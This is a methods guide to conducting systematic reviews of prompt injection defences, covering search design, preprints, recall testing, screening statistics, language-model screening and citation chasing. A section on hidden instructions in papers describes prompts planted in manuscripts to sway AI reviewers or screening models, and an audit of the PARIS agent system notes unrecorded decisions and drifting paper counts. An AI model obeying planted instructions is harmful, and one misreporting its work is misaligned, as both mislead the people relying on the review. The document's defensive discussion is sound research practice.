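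The search is weakest in its two attack terms, prompt injection and jailbreak. It misses a relevant paper on tool poisoning if the abstract mentions neither. It also misses a paper that refers to "AI agents" throughout and uses none of the six system terms. The search is especially likely to miss papers in some of the categories that the review takes from NIST. The mitigations there include unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, and watermarking, which marks generated text so that software can recognise it. Researchers can write about either without mentioning prompt injection.

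Language models can suggest synonyms for a search string, but reviewers should not let them write it unaided. Moghaddam and Alipour report on a model trained on 10,346 search queries from the PROSPERO registry. Its searches found a median of 85% of the relevant studies, but reviewers would have had to read many irrelevant records for each useful one. Librarians judged the queries good starting points that still needed checking. In Moghaddam and Alipour's own procedure, people first define the concepts and a set of must-find papers. The model then proposes terms, a person edits the string, a second searcher reviews it, and the team tests it against the must-find papers until it performs acceptably.

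### What Scopus and Google Scholar can find

Correia and colleagues found 217 records in Scopus. They added the academic references from the parts of the NIST report on mitigating prompt injection, which brought the total to 250 after they removed duplicates. They describe the studies in the finished review as available as of August 2025.

Scopus covers journals and conference proceedings well, but it has gaps even there. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that Scopus lacked 123 of 2,088 computer systems conference papers (about 6%), while Google Scholar had all of them.

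Scopus is much weaker on preprints. It holds more than two million of them, from arXiv and six other servers, according to Imperial College London's library guide *Additional search results*. However, an ordinary search shows published documents and lists preprints on a separate tab. Elsevier's help page *What are preprints?* says that Scopus includes preprints only for authors who already have a peer-reviewed publication there. Newcomers' first preprints are therefore missing, and newcomers write many of the papers in a young field.

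Correia and colleagues treated Scopus as a source of peer-reviewed work, but they note that some of the NIST references are preprints. Preprints could therefore enter their review if NIST had cited them or if the team added them later. The 17 later additions include two prominent defences from AI companies. In Google's CaMeL, one model plans the task and a separate one reads untrusted data. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on written rules about permitted content. Missing both is a serious gap in the original search. The team explains that it added the 17 because they represent important strategies absent from the first set, but it does not explain how it found them, so readers cannot tell which other papers it would have added if it had known about them.

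The gap also affects the review's conclusions. Correia and colleagues call specialised defences against indirect prompt injection underexplored. Wang and colleagues, whose search ended on 20 October 2025, found 41 papers on defences, and 16 of those defences control what an agent does, for instance by blocking actions that untrusted text has influenced. Some of the 16 may have appeared in the weeks between the two reviews' cutoffs, but the difference in sources more likely explains most of the discrepancy. A researcher who picked a topic from the list of underexplored areas could therefore find it crowded.

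Wang and colleagues searched Google Scholar by hand. They used the phrases "prompt injection defense", "LLM agent security" and "LLM agent prompt injection" to find defences, and two similar phrases to find attacks. Google Scholar is free and covers preprints as well as published papers. It can also search the full text, so it may find a paper even if the abstract uses different terms.

That paper may still rank too far down the list for anyone to see it. Haddaway, Collins and colleagues (2015) found in *The Role of Google Scholar in Evidence Reviews* that Google Scholar displayed only the first 1,000 results and did not explain their order. It also limited a query to 256 characters and did not allow OR groups inside brackets, so a string like the one above would not have worked. Some of these limits may have changed since. Wang and colleagues do not say how many results they read for each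 query. Their 41 papers are best understood as the ones that ranked high enough for them to notice and that they judged relevant.

Studies of Google Scholar seem to disagree about whether it is good enough to use alone for a systematic search, mainly because they test different things. Gehanno, Rollin and Darmoni (2013), in *Is the coverage of google scholar enough to be used alone*, looked up 738 studies from 29 medical reviews individually and found all of them. Boeker, Vach and Motschall (2013), in *Google Scholar as replacement for systematic literature searches*, object that such tests only show that a paper is present, when a reviewer who does not yet know its title has to find it with a topic search. When Haddaway and colleagues ran similar topic searches in Google Scholar and Web of Science, the results overlapped by only 10% to 67%, and Google Scholar missed important literature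 in five of six cases. They recommend it as a supplement to other sources.

A team reviewing defences against prompt injection could run a full search string on arXiv and in one or two databases of published work, then use Google Scholar to find papers that use unusual terms. Clarivate's *Preprint Citation Index* covers whole repositories, including arXiv, without Scopus's condition about authors.

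### Grey literature

Grey literature is material that commercial academic publishers have not issued, such as theses, government papers and company reports. In AI security it includes system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and known risks, and blog posts on new attacks. A system card may include the success rate of prompt injections against the actual product, data that outside researchers can rarely obtain.

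Neither search was suited to finding such documents. Scopus does not cover company blogs, and Haddaway and colleagues explain that Google Scholar looked for a title followed closely by a list of authors, and for a section of references. Many company pages have neither. In one test, their general Google Scholar search found none of the 84 documents that an environmental review had found by searching 16 organisations' websites by hand.

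Correia and colleagues found no academic work in two of the NIST categories, monitoring a system for attacks and restricting how people may use it. Yet they describe restrictions on use as widely deployed, and monitoring as common. Companies are using these defences without writing papers about them, so a review limited to academic work will largely miss measures that many products rely on.

A team that wants grey literature should name the organisations in its protocol, such as the main model developers and national cybersecurity agencies, and search each site on a recorded date. Hand searching takes time but can be limited. *PRISMA-S*, a checklist for reporting literature searches (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), cites a review that found 22 additional documents by searching 22 organisations' websites. The team should also save a copy of each page, because companies revise and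 delete them. Company figures deserve some suspicion because the developer chose what to test and publish, but so do figures from researchers testing a defence they invented. The rule that a document must describe its method applies to both.

### Whether to admit preprints

Limiting a review to published work keeps out unreviewed papers whose results may later change, but it also misses many papers permanently and includes the rest late. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) traced computer science preprints posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. Journals or conferences had published 65.7% under the same title and 11.4% under a changed one, which leaves nearly a quarter unpublished. Some of those had failed peer review, but others were never meant for submission.

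For a fast-moving subject such as prompt injection, it is usually better to admit preprints under the same rules as other papers and record which papers have passed peer review. The team can then calculate its main result with and without the unreviewed papers. If the success rate of adaptive attacks is about the same either way, the objection to including preprints is much weaker. If it differs, the team should report both figures. Correia and colleagues' mixed arrangement is harder to defend because it admits an unreviewed paper that NIST cited but excludes a similar one that NIST did not.

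Preprints can also change between versions. Suppose researchers post a preprint about a defence in March and report that 2% of attacks succeed against it. In June they replace the preprint after trying stronger attacks, and report 30%. A conference publishes the paper in November under a new title. A reviewer who treats these as three papers counts one defence three times, and one who keeps only the first copy found may record 2% instead of 30%.

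The protocol should treat all versions of a paper as one study. A sensible rule is to extract results from the latest version available at the evidence cutoff, note its version number and date, and record any important figure that changed between versions. A rise from 2% to 30%, for example, is evidence about how reliable the original test was.

Databases give little help with this. Scopus keeps only the latest version of a preprint and does not link it to the published article, and Clarivate's preprint records lack full version information, so reviewers have to check the version history on the preprint server. Matching titles is also unreliable, because according to the figures above, about one in seven published preprints had changed title. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend removing duplicates automatically, then having a person check the doubtful groups and the studies with several reports.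 Comparing authors and abstracts as well as titles will catch most renamed papers.

### Testing the search with known papers

A team can estimate recall by checking whether its search finds papers that it already knows to be relevant. Software engineers often call such a known-paper set a quasi-gold standard. Lagisz and colleagues describe a simple way to run the test:

1. Before writing the string, collect relevant papers from varied sources, such as earlier reviews, experts' recommendations and reference lists. Avoid the databases that the review will search.
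2. Look up each paper in the database by its identifier, usually a DOI, and join the identifiers with OR.
3. Combine that list with the search string using AND. The results are the known papers that the string finds.
4. Replace AND with NOT, putting the list first, to see the known papers that the string misses.
5. Read their titles and abstracts, add any missing terms and record each change.

If the search finds 24 of 30 known papers, its estimated recall is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. Thirty papers are a small sample, so the true figure could be quite different. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval:

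[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed recall (0.8), n is the number of known papers (30) and z is 1.96, which gives an interval of roughly 63% to 90%. Finding 80 of 100 known papers would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%. Even finding all 30 papers in the smaller set would be compatible with a true recall of 89%.

Perhaps four of the six missing papers are not in the database, and the search string misses the other two. The string's recall within the database is then 24 out of 26, or 92%, and better search terms would find at most two of the missing papers. To find the other four, the team has to search elsewhere. *Systematization of Vulnerability Discovery Knowledge* (2019), the protocol for a security review, chose its sources by listing who had published its known papers. For prompt injection, the same method would lead to arXiv.

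Reviewers disagree about how high a search's recall should be. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024), a computing review, cites a suggested threshold of 70%, while *Review on Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) cites 80%. Moghaddam and Alipour are stricter and count a model-written search string as failing if it misses known studies. Lagisz and colleagues reject any universal value and leave the decision to the team. That seems right, because a few missing papers can matter more to a team estimating how often defences fail than to one classifying types of defence.

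Meeting a recall threshold also means little when the test set is tiny. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* reports a recall of 100% and calls it significantly better than 70%, but the test covered only eight relevant papers. The Wilson interval for eight out of eight extends down to 68%, so the true recall could be below the threshold.

The interval assumes that the known papers are a random sample of all the relevant ones, which they rarely are. Reviewers tend to know famous papers, which use the standard terms and are easy to find, so the recall estimate will usually be too high. Revising the search string can inflate the estimate further. *On Using Network Science in Mining Developers Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2017) had 50 known papers, and its first string missed 16 of them, a recall of 68%. After the reviewers inspected the missed papers and added terms, the search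 found all 50. The new string was surely better, but the 100% recall is weak evidence of how well it finds other papers, because the reviewers had used the known papers to revise it. A team with 50 known papers could use half of them to improve the string and keep the rest for a final test.

Few teams run or report such tests. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from 2022 across many disciplines and 100 protocols from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. They found one reported test in each group. Neither Correia and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report one.

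### Logging the search so that others can repeat it

PRISMA-S is a 16-item extension of the PRISMA checklist for searches. It applies to scoping and rapid reviews as well as full systematic reviews and, like PRISMA, covers only reporting. Its main requirement is that the team report the search for every source exactly as they ran it, preferably copied and pasted. A retyped search string can lose a bracket or the setting that restricted it to titles, and so return different papers.

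Rethlefsen and colleagues also ask for the name of each database and the platform the team used to search it, the date of the last search, any limits and the reasons for them, and the number of records from each source. Teams should say how they removed duplicates, whether they followed citations or wrote to authors, and whether another searcher reviewed the search string. For a web search, they should state how many results they read, why they stopped, and whether they tried to keep the search engine from personalising the results.

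The two prompt injection reviews report these details unevenly.

| Detail | Correia and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Scopus, plus references from the NIST report | Google Scholar |
| Search terms | Full string and the fields searched | Five short queries, without settings |
| Date | Studies available as of August 2025; no date for the search itself | Selection ended on 20 October 2025 |
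| Records found | 217 from Scopus; 250 with the NIST references | Only the selected papers: 41 on defences and 37 on attacks |
| Where reading stopped | Does not arise, as they took all the results | Not stated |
| Removal of duplicates | Gives the number left, not the method | Not stated |

Another team could run Correia and colleagues' search string in Scopus today, limit it to the same period and expect about 217 records. According to Rethlefsen and colleagues, a drastically different number would point to an error in the published search or a major change in the database. Nobody can check Wang and colleagues' search this way, because they don't report how many results they looked at. This omission is a smaller fault in an SoK than in a systematic review, but readers still can't tell whether the team rejected a paper or never saw it.

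The log should go in a permanent archive that gives it a DOI, such as OSF or Zenodo, because a journal's supplementary files can disappear. Rethlefsen and colleagues suggest including the lists of records before and after removing duplicates, without the abstracts, which are under copyright. PRISMA-S has no item for the known-paper test, so a team that runs one should add the list of known papers, the search string it tested and any of those papers the final search still missed.

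## Screening the search results

Even a good search returns many papers that mention prompt injection without testing a defence against it. Reviewers remove them by screening each record against the eligibility criteria, first by title and abstract and then by full text.

### Titles and abstracts, then full texts

Abstracts often leave out details such as whether the attacks were adaptive, so reviewers can't apply some criteria until they read the full text. When screening abstracts, they should keep any record that the abstract doesn't clearly rule out.

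The reason for this advice is that wrongly excluding a record does more harm than wrongly keeping one. A reviewer who wrongly keeps a record spends perhaps half an hour reading the paper before dropping it. Nobody looks again at an excluded record, so a wrong exclusion lasts unless citation chasing happens to bring the paper back. Suppose a paper breaks three published defences, but its abstract mentions only "guardrail robustness". If a tired screener excludes it, the review will present those defences as unbroken, and a developer may choose one of them.

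Screening abstracts is slow work. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, cite an earlier measurement of about 89 seconds per record. At that speed, one person needs about 25 hours to screen 1,000 records.

### Piloting and double screening

Before they start, reviewers should pilot the criteria on about twenty papers. If only 5% of the search results are relevant, twenty random records will contain about one relevant paper, which is too few to test the criteria. The team should therefore add some papers known to be relevant and some that are hard to classify. Papers on guardrails are a good source of hard cases, because a guardrail may block planted instructions, harmful requests from the user, or both. After changing a criterion, the team should test it on new records, since everyone remembers the discussion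 of the old ones.

In double screening, two people screen every record without seeing each other's decisions. They then discuss any records they disagree on, and a third person decides if they can't agree. Some teams skip the discussion and keep any record that either person voted to include, which means more reading but fewer missed papers.

Huotala and colleagues use the Condorcet jury theorem to explain why several screeners are better than one. The theorem says that a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, if each voter is right more than half the time and judges independently. If each reviewer is right about 90% of records, two reviewers will both be right on 81%, both be wrong on 1% and disagree on 18%. If an equally good third reviewer settles the disagreements, the team gets 2.8% of records wrong, compared with 10% for one person. Real reviewers gain less, because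 a vague abstract tends to mislead all of them in the same way.

### Cohen's kappa

Teams that screen in pairs usually report how well the two reviewers agreed. Suppose they screen 1,000 records with these results:

| | Reviewer B includes | Reviewer B excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A includes | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Reviewer A excludes | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

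They made the same decision on 960 records, so their raw agreement is 96%. But most records in any search are obviously irrelevant, and two people who each excluded 92% of them at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer includes 8% of the records, so by chance they would both include 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of them and both exclude 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.8528, and

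κ = (0.96 − 0.8528) ÷ (1 − 0.8528) = 0.1072 ÷ 0.1472 ≈ 0.73

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement.

Kappa also depends on how many records are relevant. If the same reviewers disagreed on 40 records out of 1,000 but each included 500, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.92. Huotala and colleagues call this the prevalence problem, and they use a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, AC1 is about 0.95. Neither kappa nor AC1 makes it obvious that at least one reviewer wanted to include 100 records and that they agreed on only 60 of them. If a team publishes all four counts, readers can see this and calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

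The four counts also give a rough estimate of how many eligible papers both reviewers missed. Each reviewer kept 80 records, including 60 (75%) of the records the other kept. If all the records they kept were eligible and their mistakes were independent, there would be about 80 × 80 ÷ 60 ≈ 107 eligible papers. Each reviewer would have missed about 27 of them, and about 7 would have been missed by both. But some of the 40 disputed records will turn out to be irrelevant, which makes the estimate too high, and reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult papers, which makes it too low.

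Teams should calculate kappa from the decisions reviewers made before discussing them. Even then, kappa measures only consistency, so two reviewers who misread a criterion in the same way can have a high kappa and still select the wrong papers.

### How three security reviews screened their records

Correia and colleagues began with 250 records. They excluded 154 that did not propose, implement and benchmark a defence against prompt injection, 18 about models that do more than take and return text, 6 that were not freely available and 1 that was not in English. That left 71 studies, and they later added 17 for a total of 88. Of the 71, 52 came from the 217 Scopus records and 19 from the 33 records that only the NIST report supplied. It is not surprising that a larger share of the NIST records were eligible, because the experts behind that report had already selected them.

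Correia and colleagues don't say in their methods section who screened the records, how many people did, whether they ran a pilot, or how often screeners agreed. They also don't separate papers excluded on the abstract from those excluded after a full reading. The paper has eight authors, and a second person could have screened 250 abstracts in about six hours, so they may well have screened in pairs, but readers can't tell. Whether they did matters little for the one paper excluded for its language, but a great deal for the 154 excluded for not benchmarking a defence, because reviewers can easily differ about what counts as doing so. If a lone screener got 5% of those wrong, the review would be missing about 8 studies, equal to more than a tenth of the 71 it kept.

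Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe their screening much more fully in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of AI systems that sort security alerts for human analysts. Their searches found 1,842 records. After removing duplicates, two raters independently coded the remaining 1,391 by title and abstract, with a kappa of 0.82, and settled their disagreements by consensus with another coauthor. They kept 284 records and released the table of agreements and disagreements. If each rater initially kept about 284, a kappa of 0.82 means that they disagreed on roughly 80 records, which is normal for a topic with unclear boundaries.

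The kappa of 0.82 covers only the first round, so citing it as evidence for the whole selection overstates what it shows. Ndichu and colleagues then kept 92 of the 284 papers after reading them in full, and they did not double-code those decisions. One criterion at that stage was methodological transparency, which is harder to judge than whether a paper is about security alerts.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen collections of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. Young and Moody independently screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and resolved differences by discussion. They give no agreement figure for their screening, although they criticise all thirteen collections for not reporting one for their labels. They do report that every disagreement over full texts was about whether a collection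 tests refusal of malicious requests or avoidance of insecure code, so that is the rule another team would need to word most carefully.

Young and Moody also disclose that only one of them screened the exclusions they call Tier 3, which are collections they cite only as background. The other author audited that list as a whole, without checking each entry. This is reasonable for collections that are plainly off topic, but not every case was clear. They read eight borderline candidates in full and moved one into the review. They partly make up for the single screener by documenting the excluded candidates and the reasons for excluding them, so readers can challenge particular decisions.

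Teams short of time often have one person screen everything and a second check a sample of the exclusions. This catches a screener who has badly misunderstood the criteria, but it can't show that few papers were wrongly excluded. Ndichu and colleagues excluded 1,107 records in the first round. If someone had checked 100 of these at random and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 3.7% by the Wilson formula (used earlier to test searches), or about 40 papers.

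### How language models screen

The first round involves reading short texts and applying written rules, so many teams now try to hand it to a language model. In the simplest setup, software sends the model the eligibility criteria with the title and abstract of one record at a time, and the model returns "include" or "exclude" with a short reason. Teams can also have the model judge each criterion separately and use code to combine the results, for example by keeping a record that meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. If the model gives probabilities, the team can lower the threshold for inclusion to miss fewer relevant papers, but it will then have to read more irrelevant ones.

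Published results for this approach vary widely. The table below includes results that Moghaddam and Alipour summarise in the ARISMA guidelines and others that Huotala and colleagues collected. One comes from *PARIS*, in which Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) built a system of fifteen AI agents to carry out a whole review. All rows but the last are second-hand summaries.

| Test | Relevant papers found | Work saved | Reported by |
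|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on 43,480 articles about opioid policy | No wrong exclusions in the final check, with an upper bound of 5% | 1,738 articles left to assess | Moghaddam and Alipour |
| GPT-4o with refined prompts, in a review that its team keeps updating | 100% of the studies in the finished review | 65% to 85%, simulated | Moghaddam and Alipour |
| otto-SR, an automated review workflow | 96.7%, against 81.7% for human reviewers | Not given | Cruz and colleagues |
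| GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22,666 medical papers | 97.1% | 65% | Huotala and colleagues |
| Five models on software engineering papers | Up to 98%, but only 27% of the papers kept were relevant | Not given | Huotala and colleagues |
| Eight newer models on a sample from 24 software engineering reviews | 41% on average | Not given | Huotala and colleagues |

The opioid result shows why a percentage needs a denominator. Moghaddam and Alipour don't specify whether the 5% limit applies to the relevant papers or the excluded ones. Most teams would be satisfied with losing at most 5% of the relevant papers. But if up to 5% of the excluded papers were relevant, the model could have discarded nearly 2,100 relevant papers, which is more papers than it kept.

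The last row of the table comes from its largest test on computing papers. Huotala and colleagues used 34,528 records from 24 published software engineering reviews. The original reviewers had included 12% of these records. The team ran two new models on all the records and eight on a sample of 1,726, and compared them with seven older models. On the sample, the newer models missed 59% of the relevant papers and the older ones missed 49%. The newer models were stricter, so a slightly larger share of the papers they kept were relevant. GPT-4o, an older model, missed the fewest relevant papers (36%), while the newer Claude Opus 4.7 missed 62%. A team that picks the newest model because it does best on general tests could miss more relevant papers.

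The share of relevant papers missed depended even more on the review being screened than on the model. On the full set of records, it ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another, which also raises doubts about the test itself. In the review with the worst result, the models' decisions correlated negatively with the reviewers', which suggests that the written criteria don't fully describe what the reviewers did. Two of the 24 reviews contain no excluded papers, so they don't resemble an ordinary screening task. Huotala and colleagues also ran most of the newer models at low reasoning effort and used the same prompt for every review. The models would probably have missed fewer relevant papers with a prompt tuned to the particular review or a lower threshold for inclusion.

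Even so, reviewers in AI security may not match the medical results. Medical reviewers can often define eligibility by a disease, a treatment and a measured outcome, whereas terms like "defence", "agent" and "adaptive" have less settled meanings. Software engineering has the same problem. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined why models and people disagreed on more than 1,000 papers from six reviews in that field. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry. In a review of AI used for software testing, models kept several papers on the testing of AI, although the criteria explicitly distinguished the two. Models could easily make a similar mistake in AI security, where many papers use language models to detect attacks and many others study attacks on them.

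Some errors came from how the criteria were written. One model often gave the correct reason but the wrong decision when an exclusion criterion contained "not". In another case, the reviewers meant a paper to qualify if it met either of two criteria, but the models sometimes required both. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend judging each criterion separately and combining the answers in code, which in theory removes the problem. But when Huotala and colleagues, who include Mäntylä, combined the answers in code, each model missed ten more relevant papers on average, probably because a single wrong judgement was now enough to exclude a paper. They changed the prompt at the same time, so the test doesn't show whether combining the answers in code caused the extra misses.

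The models also caught some human mistakes. In the review of time pressure in software teams, both models flagged a paper directly on the topic that both human screeners had overlooked, so human decisions are an imperfect standard for judging models. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, a 2026 study, compares one reviewer, a team and seven model runs on the same 1,131 records. It measures recall against a better standard, a set of 316 papers that the researchers had verified as eligible.

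Readers can sometimes check the agreement figures in such studies. In one of the six reviews, which covered generative AI in education, Mäntylä and colleagues report that people included 8 of 100 papers, the models included 23, and kappa was 0.71. But those counts allow a kappa of at most 0.45, reached if all 8 papers were among the 23, when raw agreement would be 85% and chance agreement 73%. Either one of the three numbers is wrong or the kappa refers to a different way of combining the models' answers.

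Screening with several models helps less than adding several people, because models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Huotala and colleagues found that the models mostly agreed with one another, with an average AC1 of 0.83, but some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes. When models disagree about a record, at least one must be wrong, so a person can check those records first.

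### When a model may exclude records alone

ARISMA's advice on screening is cautious. Moghaddam and Alipour drew on existing standards and published tests, and then consulted 21 researchers and information specialists. They describe three levels of trust:

- **Low trust:** the model ranks or labels records, and people make every decision.
- **Moderate trust:** the model recommends exclusions, and a person checks each one until the model reaches a recall on a pilot set that the team chose beforehand.
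- **High stakes:** in reviews that will feed into official guidelines or statistical pooling, the model acts as a second reviewer or a preliminary filter. It may exclude records alone only if the team has evidence that it works in that field and explains the decision.

Moghaddam and Alipour leave full-text decisions to people at every level, though a model can identify passages relevant to a criterion. They don't set a universal threshold for recall and acknowledge that their levels are a recommendation based on mixed evidence.

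That trust requires a large pilot. By the Wilson formula, a model must find all of 73 relevant papers before a team can be reasonably sure that its recall is at least 95%. Correia and colleagues' 250 records contained only 71 eligible studies, so even screening every record by hand would not have produced enough for the test. Ndichu and colleagues kept about one record in five after the first round. They would have needed to double-screen about 360 records to find 73 relevant ones, leaving some 1,030 for the model. Delegating exclusions therefore makes sense mainly for very large searches and for reviews the same team will update many times with the same criteria. For a few hundred records, a model is more useful as an extra screener whose disagreements prompt a second look.

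A pilot also goes out of date. Vendors change hosted models without notice, so Moghaddam and Alipour tell teams to repeat the calibration whenever the model, prompt, criteria or mix of sources changes, or when the model misses a paper the team knows is relevant.

Readers should also look for evidence that the people assigned to check the model did so. The PARIS system stops for a researcher to decide on borderline papers and to approve the collection and the outline. When Cruz and colleagues audited two complete runs, they found that some of these decisions had gone unrecorded or had passed to someone or something else, and that the agents' counts of papers drifted as the work moved between them. A team using a model should publish the model's name and version, the full prompt, every recommendation the model made and every decision that a person overturned.

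### Instructions hidden in papers

A model that screens papers reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. Correia and colleagues mention academic papers with hidden prompts that tell AI reviewers to write favourable reports. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) classes these prompts as indirect prompt injection and warns that they could also bias literature summaries. *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear effect from planting such a prompt in two rejected papers and having GPT-4o review them. But this was a small static test of a crude prompt, and a better one may work.

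An AI security paper can disrupt automated screening even if its authors are honest. Papers on prompt injection often print examples of the attack, and screening software may pass one to the model along with the rest of the text. The instruction in the example could make the model include an irrelevant paper, which would waste half an hour of a reviewer's time. It would be worse if the model excluded a relevant paper, because the review might then miss it.

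The model may also return something that is neither "include" nor "exclude". Huotala and colleagues' software repeated the request when an answer was not in the required format. In a review of attacks, it would be safer to log these cases and have a person screen the paper.

A filter against injections offers limited protection, since Nasr and colleagues broke many published defences. Limiting what a successful injection can do is more reliable. The screening model should handle one record at a time and have no tools, so that a planted instruction can't affect other records or send anything out. For full texts, the team can expose white or microscopic lettering by comparing the text extracted from a PDF with what is visible on the page. It can also include a few papers with known injections in the pilot and check whether the model's decisions change.

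## Following citations backwards and forwards

Citation chasing can find papers that a keyword search misses because they use unusual terms. In backward chasing, reviewers check the reference lists of the papers they have included. In forward chasing, they look for later papers that cite the included ones. For example, a paper on tool poisoning that the search missed probably cites earlier work on prompt injection, so reviewers can find it by checking which papers cite that work.

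Software engineers call the method snowballing, and many follow the procedure that Wohlin (2014) set out in *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies*.

### The procedure

Citation chasing begins from a start set, a group of papers that the reviewers have already read in full and decided to include. Wohlin wants these to come from different publishers, years and authors, because researchers in separate communities may not cite each other. For prompt injection, a varied start set might include a paper on a defence that retrains the model, a paper on one that restricts an agent's actions, a company's technical report and a paper on attacks against other people's defences.

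Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching*, present the TARCiS statement, ten recommendations that 27 experts agreed through rounds of questionnaires. They advise starting from every paper that the database search led the team to include, since nobody knows how many are enough. The team then works in rounds:

1. Go through the reference list of each paper in the start set. Drop entries that fail simple criteria, such as date or language, and those already examined.
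2. Look up each paper in a citation index, such as Google Scholar, and list the later papers that cite it.
3. Screen both lists by the same criteria as the database results, reading the full text before including anything.
4. Use the newly included papers as the start set for the next round.
5. When a round adds nothing, write to the authors of the included papers to ask what is missing. If they suggest an eligible paper, chase its citations too.

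Reviewers should not chase citations from a paper until they are sure of including it. If they drop it later, they also have to remove any papers they found only through it.

Wohlin tested the procedure by repeating a review of how well companies can predict the cost of software projects from other companies' data.

| Round | Papers chased from | Candidates examined | New papers included |
|---|---|---|---|
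| Start set (Google Scholar search) | – | 13 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 223 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 33 | 0 |

The 11 papers closely matched what two earlier teams had found by searching databases. This is encouraging, though Wohlin had read the earlier work and remembered roughly how many papers to expect.

A strict screener who read only titles would have wrongly rejected 5 of the 11. Wohlin therefore also looked at where and how a paper cited each reference. Hirt and colleagues recommend downloading the references from a citation index, which supplies abstracts and makes it easier to remove duplicates. Reading the printed reference list is still useful in AI security, because indexes often leave out websites and company documents. A language model can help by ranking the references in long lists, but Moghaddam and Alipour warn against letting it silently discard papers unless the team has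 validated it as it would for ordinary screening.

### When to stop, and what to report

Wohlin's rule is to stop when a full round of following citations in both directions adds nothing. An empty result in one direction is not enough, as Wohlin, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) show in *Successful Combination of Database Search and Snowballing for Identification of Primary Studies*. They repeated a review of collaboration between industry and universities. A Scopus search found 9 papers, and following citations in both directions until nothing new appeared brought the total to 43.

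They then worked out how many papers less laborious procedures would have found. Finishing backward chasing before starting forward chasing would have found 38. Finishing forward chasing first would have found 23, because the 9 starting papers were recent and few others had cited them within the review's time limit. Alternating single rounds, backward first, would have found 40. A team reviewing prompt injection defences will also start mostly from recent papers, so it should go backward first.

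Some teams stop much sooner. *Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025), a review about digital twins, examined 1,666 references and 586 citing papers in one round and added 27 studies. It cites the low inclusion rate, 1.19%, as evidence that little remained to find. This is a weak reason for stopping, since the rate is low mainly because reference lists contain so many papers on other subjects. The 27 new studies also had reference lists, which could have led to more.

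Screening time is a better reason to limit citation chasing, but it applies mostly to the first round. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) followed citations from 382 papers and had 5,152 records left after a first removal of duplicates. Only 13 led to new papers. Screening the records at 89 seconds each, the speed Huotala and colleagues cite, would take about 127 hours, or nearly ten hours for each paper added. A second round would start from only 13 papers. If each produced as many records as a paper in the first round, the team would have about 175 to screen, which would take about four hours.

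*On the Performance of Hybrid Search Strategies for Systematic Literature Reviews* (2020) suggests, based on three software engineering reviews, that one or two rounds of citation searching may be enough. Hirt and colleagues let the review team decide when to stop, but suggest that reviewers who stop while still finding papers explain why.

They also ask teams to report:

- the starting papers, and whether the team chased backward, forward or both
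- the number of rounds and the dates of the searches
- the citation indexes and tools used
- how the team removed duplicates and screened the results
- the number of records, shown separately from the database results in the PRISMA flow diagram

According to *Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews*, backward citation chasing needs no date because its results do not change over time. That is true of a published article, but a later version of a preprint can include new references, so an AI security team should record which version it used.

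### What chasing has added to published reviews

*LLM in the Middle* identified 156 papers by searching four services and screening the results. Checking the references of those papers added 42 more, over a fifth of the final 198. The paper does not describe a forward citation search or a second round of reference checking, and it does not report how many references were examined.

A lack of search terms probably doesn't explain why the team initially missed the 42 papers. The search string had sixteen terms for security, including "attack*", "risk*" and "privacy", and most papers on attacking or defending language models would match at least one. Some of the 42 may have ranked too low in the search results for anyone to see, or a screener may have rejected them among the 1,487 records that the team excluded by title. Reviewers can check by looking for each added paper in the original search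 results. If several are there, the screening was at fault and the team should check its other exclusions.

Ndichu and colleagues, who reviewed AI systems for sorting security alerts, added 27 papers to the 92 that had passed full-text screening. They found seven of the 27 by checking the bibliographies of two competing surveys, a quick step that any team in a crowded field can copy. The other 20 include both papers found through citations and well-known background works from before 2017, so it is unclear exactly how many came from citation chasing. Correia and colleagues added 17 studies after screening, but these are not evidence for citation chasing because their source is unknown.

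Citation chasing can add far more papers to a review that starts with a small set. *Management of quality requirements in agile and rapid software development* (2020) started with 33 papers and found another 95, 69 of them through forward chasing.

| Review | Papers before chasing | Papers added | Added papers as share of total | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM in the Middle* | 156 | 42 | 21% | Backward |
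| Ndichu and colleagues | 92 | 27 | 23% | Not reported separately; includes background works |
| *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* | 382 | 13 | 3% | Both |
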